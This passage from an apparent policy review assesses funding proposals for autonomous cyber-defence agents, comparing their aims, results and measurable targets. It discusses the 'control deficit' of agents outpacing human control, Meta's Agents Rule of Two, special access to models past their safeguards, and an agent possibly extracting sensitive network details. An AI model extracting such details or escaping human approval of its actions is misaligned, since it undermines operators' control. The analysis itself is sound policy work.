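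Lohn and colleagues also wanted at least five to ten years of assured funding, because teams were small and did not know whether their projects would continue. Stable funding makes sense for a test range, which takes years to build and loses its value if nobody maintains it, but it is riskier for a particular technique. In 2021 reinforcement learning was the obvious choice, but by the end of Dstl's programme one of its contractors was getting high scores with GPT-4 without training it for the task.

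They pointed to DARPA's contest for driverless vehicles as a model for competitions. No vehicle finished the course in 2004, but five did a year later. Competitions can speed up research, but success in one may come long before the technology is in ordinary use. Waymo did not open its fully driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020.

In 2023 they worried that researchers might have to create dangerous attacking agents to train defenders, and that someone might steal these agents. General-purpose models have since become capable attackers, as the British test with GPT-6.2 Astra showed, so researchers can test defenders against strong opponents without building their own. It is still unclear whether a defender has to train against such an opponent to become good.

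Lohn and colleagues described autonomous cyber defence as a long-term ambition with no guarantee of working, but promising enough to deserve support. They also noted that some situations do not need it. A defender under attack might slow the network down or switch to manual operation so that people can keep up.

### The Army Cyber Institute's agenda

By 2026 the worry had changed from agents that could do too little to agents advancing faster than anyone's ability to control them. Dotterrer and colleagues, at the US Army Cyber Institute, call this gap the "control deficit". They developed their research agenda through three months of weekly discussions, drawing on published research, their own experience and anonymous experts. The agenda is therefore an informed judgement about priorities, as they acknowledge.

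They argue that the parts of the deficit reinforce one another. Technical faults cause distrust, which delays use. Without experience of using the technology, governments and commanders may write rules that are too strict or too lax. Weak rules also leave nobody managing the risk that attackers will use the same technology. As attackers adopt it, defenders come under pressure to deploy agents before engineers have fixed the original faults. On this account, if a programme works on only one part, the others will limit its progress.

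The research agenda has two lines of effort. One goes from technology to trust to rules, and Dotterrer and colleagues think the steps have to come in that order. Researchers should build training environments in which agents receive partial, noisy and late information and direct existing security tools. These environments will probably need data from real networks. Researchers should also develop agents that can handle networks of different sizes and explain their decisions in terms operators can use. This work would lead to trust, and experience of using the agents would then inform the rules.

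The other line of effort addresses the pressure from attackers and can start at once. It includes better tests of what AI models can do in realistic attacks, and special access for vetted defenders and military users to models whose safeguards would otherwise block their work.

Dotterrer and colleagues recommend securing agents with Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions in one agent. An agent that handles all of network defence needs all three, so developers who follow the rule will have to separate the part that reads logs from the part that acts, or have a person approve the agent's actions.

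The account of the loop is persuasive about large, high-risk deployments, but small, low-stakes ones can supply some of the experience that the loop seems to make unobtainable. Organisations have already found ways to gain experience without completing every earlier step. Microsoft and Darktrace sell products that take a few reversible actions by themselves, and the US Army's agents work on a real network under supervision. Trust also does not always require an agent that can explain itself. In the university operations centre that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts began to use an agent regularly after it supplied screenshots they could check, although other changes may have helped.

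The three proposals compare as follows:

| | Dowse, 2018 | Lohn and colleagues, 2023 | Dotterrer and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap named | Manual defence cannot keep up with the volume and speed of events | Agents are rudimentary and nobody uses them operationally | Capability has outrun reliability, trust and rules |
| Work proposed | More research on the five needs | Larger simulators, test ranges, shared data, skills, prizes and thresholds for authority | Realistic training, secure and explainable agents, rules, better capability tests and special access |
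| What would count as success | Fewer events for people to analyse, faster action and perhaps no human in the loop | An agent in operational use that meets the six requirements | Agents that work on real networks while people remain able to understand and control them |
| What has happened since | An Australian centre mainly for vehicles, a British programme on network defence, and products with narrow authority | A fourth CAGE challenge, DARPA's contest in software repair, the Swedish range test and a two-year British follow-on | Too recent to judge, though the US Army has ordered a $2.6 million prototype |

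The third row has no numbers because none of the proposals sets a measurable target. A funder who followed one of them could not tell whether the research had succeeded. A usable target would name an action, a type of network, a maximum rate of wrongful actions and a date. For example, a programme might aim to build, within three years, an agent that isolates workstations on an unfamiliar office network of 500 machines, with fewer than one wrongful isolation a week and smaller total losses than the network would suffer with no defender.

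### Why expectations were not met

A shortfall justifies more spending only if lack of money helped cause it. For the years before 2021, lack of money is an obvious possible cause. Lohn and colleagues found that in 2020 one of the most advanced tools available online for applying reinforcement learning to cybersecurity was still an undergraduate's thesis project. Publications multiplied as defence laboratories and companies began to release simulators. A modest public investment in shared software seems to have opened the field to many more researchers.

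Not all earlier projects lacked money. DARPA spent $11 million on DPASA, and its successor, CSISM, still depended on descriptions that experts had to write by hand. Dstl's programme later funded a wide range of work, but the firm evidence for its trained agents came only from small networks. More funding produced more agents and better knowledge of their limits, but no general-purpose defender. To estimate how much more a larger budget would have achieved, funders would have to compare spending with results on a common test, and these programmes used different tests.

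Another possibility is that researchers spent too much on detection and too little on response. Lohn and colleagues reviewed the literature on reinforcement learning and found five times as many applications in detection as in response, the next largest category. This count covers only one branch of AI and does not measure spending, but it fits their wider finding that researchers had largely neglected action.

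This is not a reason for funders to move money away from detection, because better responses depend on better detection, as both CAGE 4 and the Swedish test showed. It would help more if detection research produced the reliable probabilities that automatic action needs. A larger misallocation was in programmes that had trusted autonomy or security in their names but funded projects on drones and vehicles.

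Perhaps the research succeeded but was never put into use. Dstl's programme offers some support for this, since it produced many early trials and then needed another contract to turn the results into something its users could adopt. The problem can be avoided. The Australian centre let companies lead the projects and own the resulting inventions, and some of them found military customers. Funders of network defence could copy that arrangement.

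However, many of the agents stayed in the laboratory because they did not perform well enough to be deployed. The better of the two Swedish agents did more harm than good against the guided attacker, and faster procurement would not have fixed that. Results did carry over to practice where laboratory conditions matched real ones. Fuzzing worked on exact copies of real programs and became routine, and language models that find software flaws went into use within months.

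The expectations may have been unreasonable. IBM researchers had conceded that detection could never be certain. The US Air Force expected new verification methods to take until after 2018, and Théron and Kott expected the same of working agents, so by those forecasts it was too early to declare a failure when Dowse gave a verdict.

Some expectations would have been unreasonable at any date. However large the budget, most alarms will be false when attacks are rare, and an agent will not know which server matters on payroll night if nobody has written it down. Expectations for narrower tasks were more reasonable, and software now does several of them, such as isolating a workstation after a strong alarm. This explanation best fits the pattern in which systems succeed at tasks with clear feedback or limited consequences and struggle with open-ended judgement. It is a reason for funders to change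 what they ask for before they increase funding.

All the proposals also come from people with a stake in the field. Dowse's department wanted the technology, and the other proposals came from researchers who consulted fellow specialists. That does not make them wrong, but none compares autonomy research with other ways to spend the same money. The comparison matters because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that good ordinary practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn of 2026. A funder should at least ask whether spending A$50 million on patching old systems would stop more intrusions than spending it on autonomy research.

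### Progress that came from elsewhere

The strongest recent advances in cyber defence came from outside trusted autonomy programmes. Dotterrer and colleagues credit much of the past decade's progress to AI agents, which reinforcement learning and large language models made practical. Companies built those language models to write, program and answer questions for paying customers, but the same models now find thousands of software flaws, investigate alerts and defend small networks without special training. A sceptic could conclude that governments should have waited, and that any specialised agent they pay for now will soon be obsolete.

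This objection is largely right about the agents themselves. A research group with a few million pounds cannot compete with the companies that train the leading models, and a defensive agent built around one technique can lose its advantage before the project ends. Waiting also has a drawback, because attackers get the new models too. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that one person can deploy an automated attack with little equipment, whereas a defender has to connect its software to many systems, validate it and coordinate the people responsible. A better model does not remove the need for that work.

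A new model also does not come with a realistic network to test it on. Test environments can outlast the agents they were built for. Researchers built CybORG for reinforcement learning, but Castro and colleagues later used it to test language models. Researchers could use a range with real software, simulated employees and good records to test whichever technique comes next. Companies can build private ranges, but outsiders cannot use them to check a vendor's results.

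Operational data is scarce for a different reason. The security companies that hold it have little incentive to share it with competitors, though they can use it to improve their own products, as CrowdStrike did with its analysts' labels. Lohn and colleagues suggest that governments could change the rules on liability, privacy and competition that discourage sharing. They also propose controlled facilities where outside researchers could train and test agents on sensitive networks without seeing the details. They admit that an agent might extract some of those details, so such a facility would need its own security research.

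Public funding is also justified because attacks spread from one organisation to another, so better defences at a hospital or small supplier protect its partners too. Lohn and colleagues argue that companies will sell good defences only to those who can pay, and that governments should therefore make them widely available. Shared test results would help even organisations that buy commercial products, because they now have to rely mostly on the vendors' own figures.

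General-purpose models can write proofs that once took specialists years, which fills part of the gap in assurance and makes ARIA's call for formal methods well timed. But proofs cannot cover a defender's judgement, and developers seldom publish tests of an agent defending a network. Independent red teams are therefore still worth funding, and they need the same ranges and data.

Rules for authority are the cheapest of these missing pieces. Lohn and colleagues propose levels of autonomy like those for driverless cars, which could rise or fall with the threat, as the US military's DEFCON alert levels do. Researchers can estimate error rates for each level, but the people who run a hospital or an army have to decide how much disruption to accept to stop an intruder, and most of the expense is the time they spend on this.
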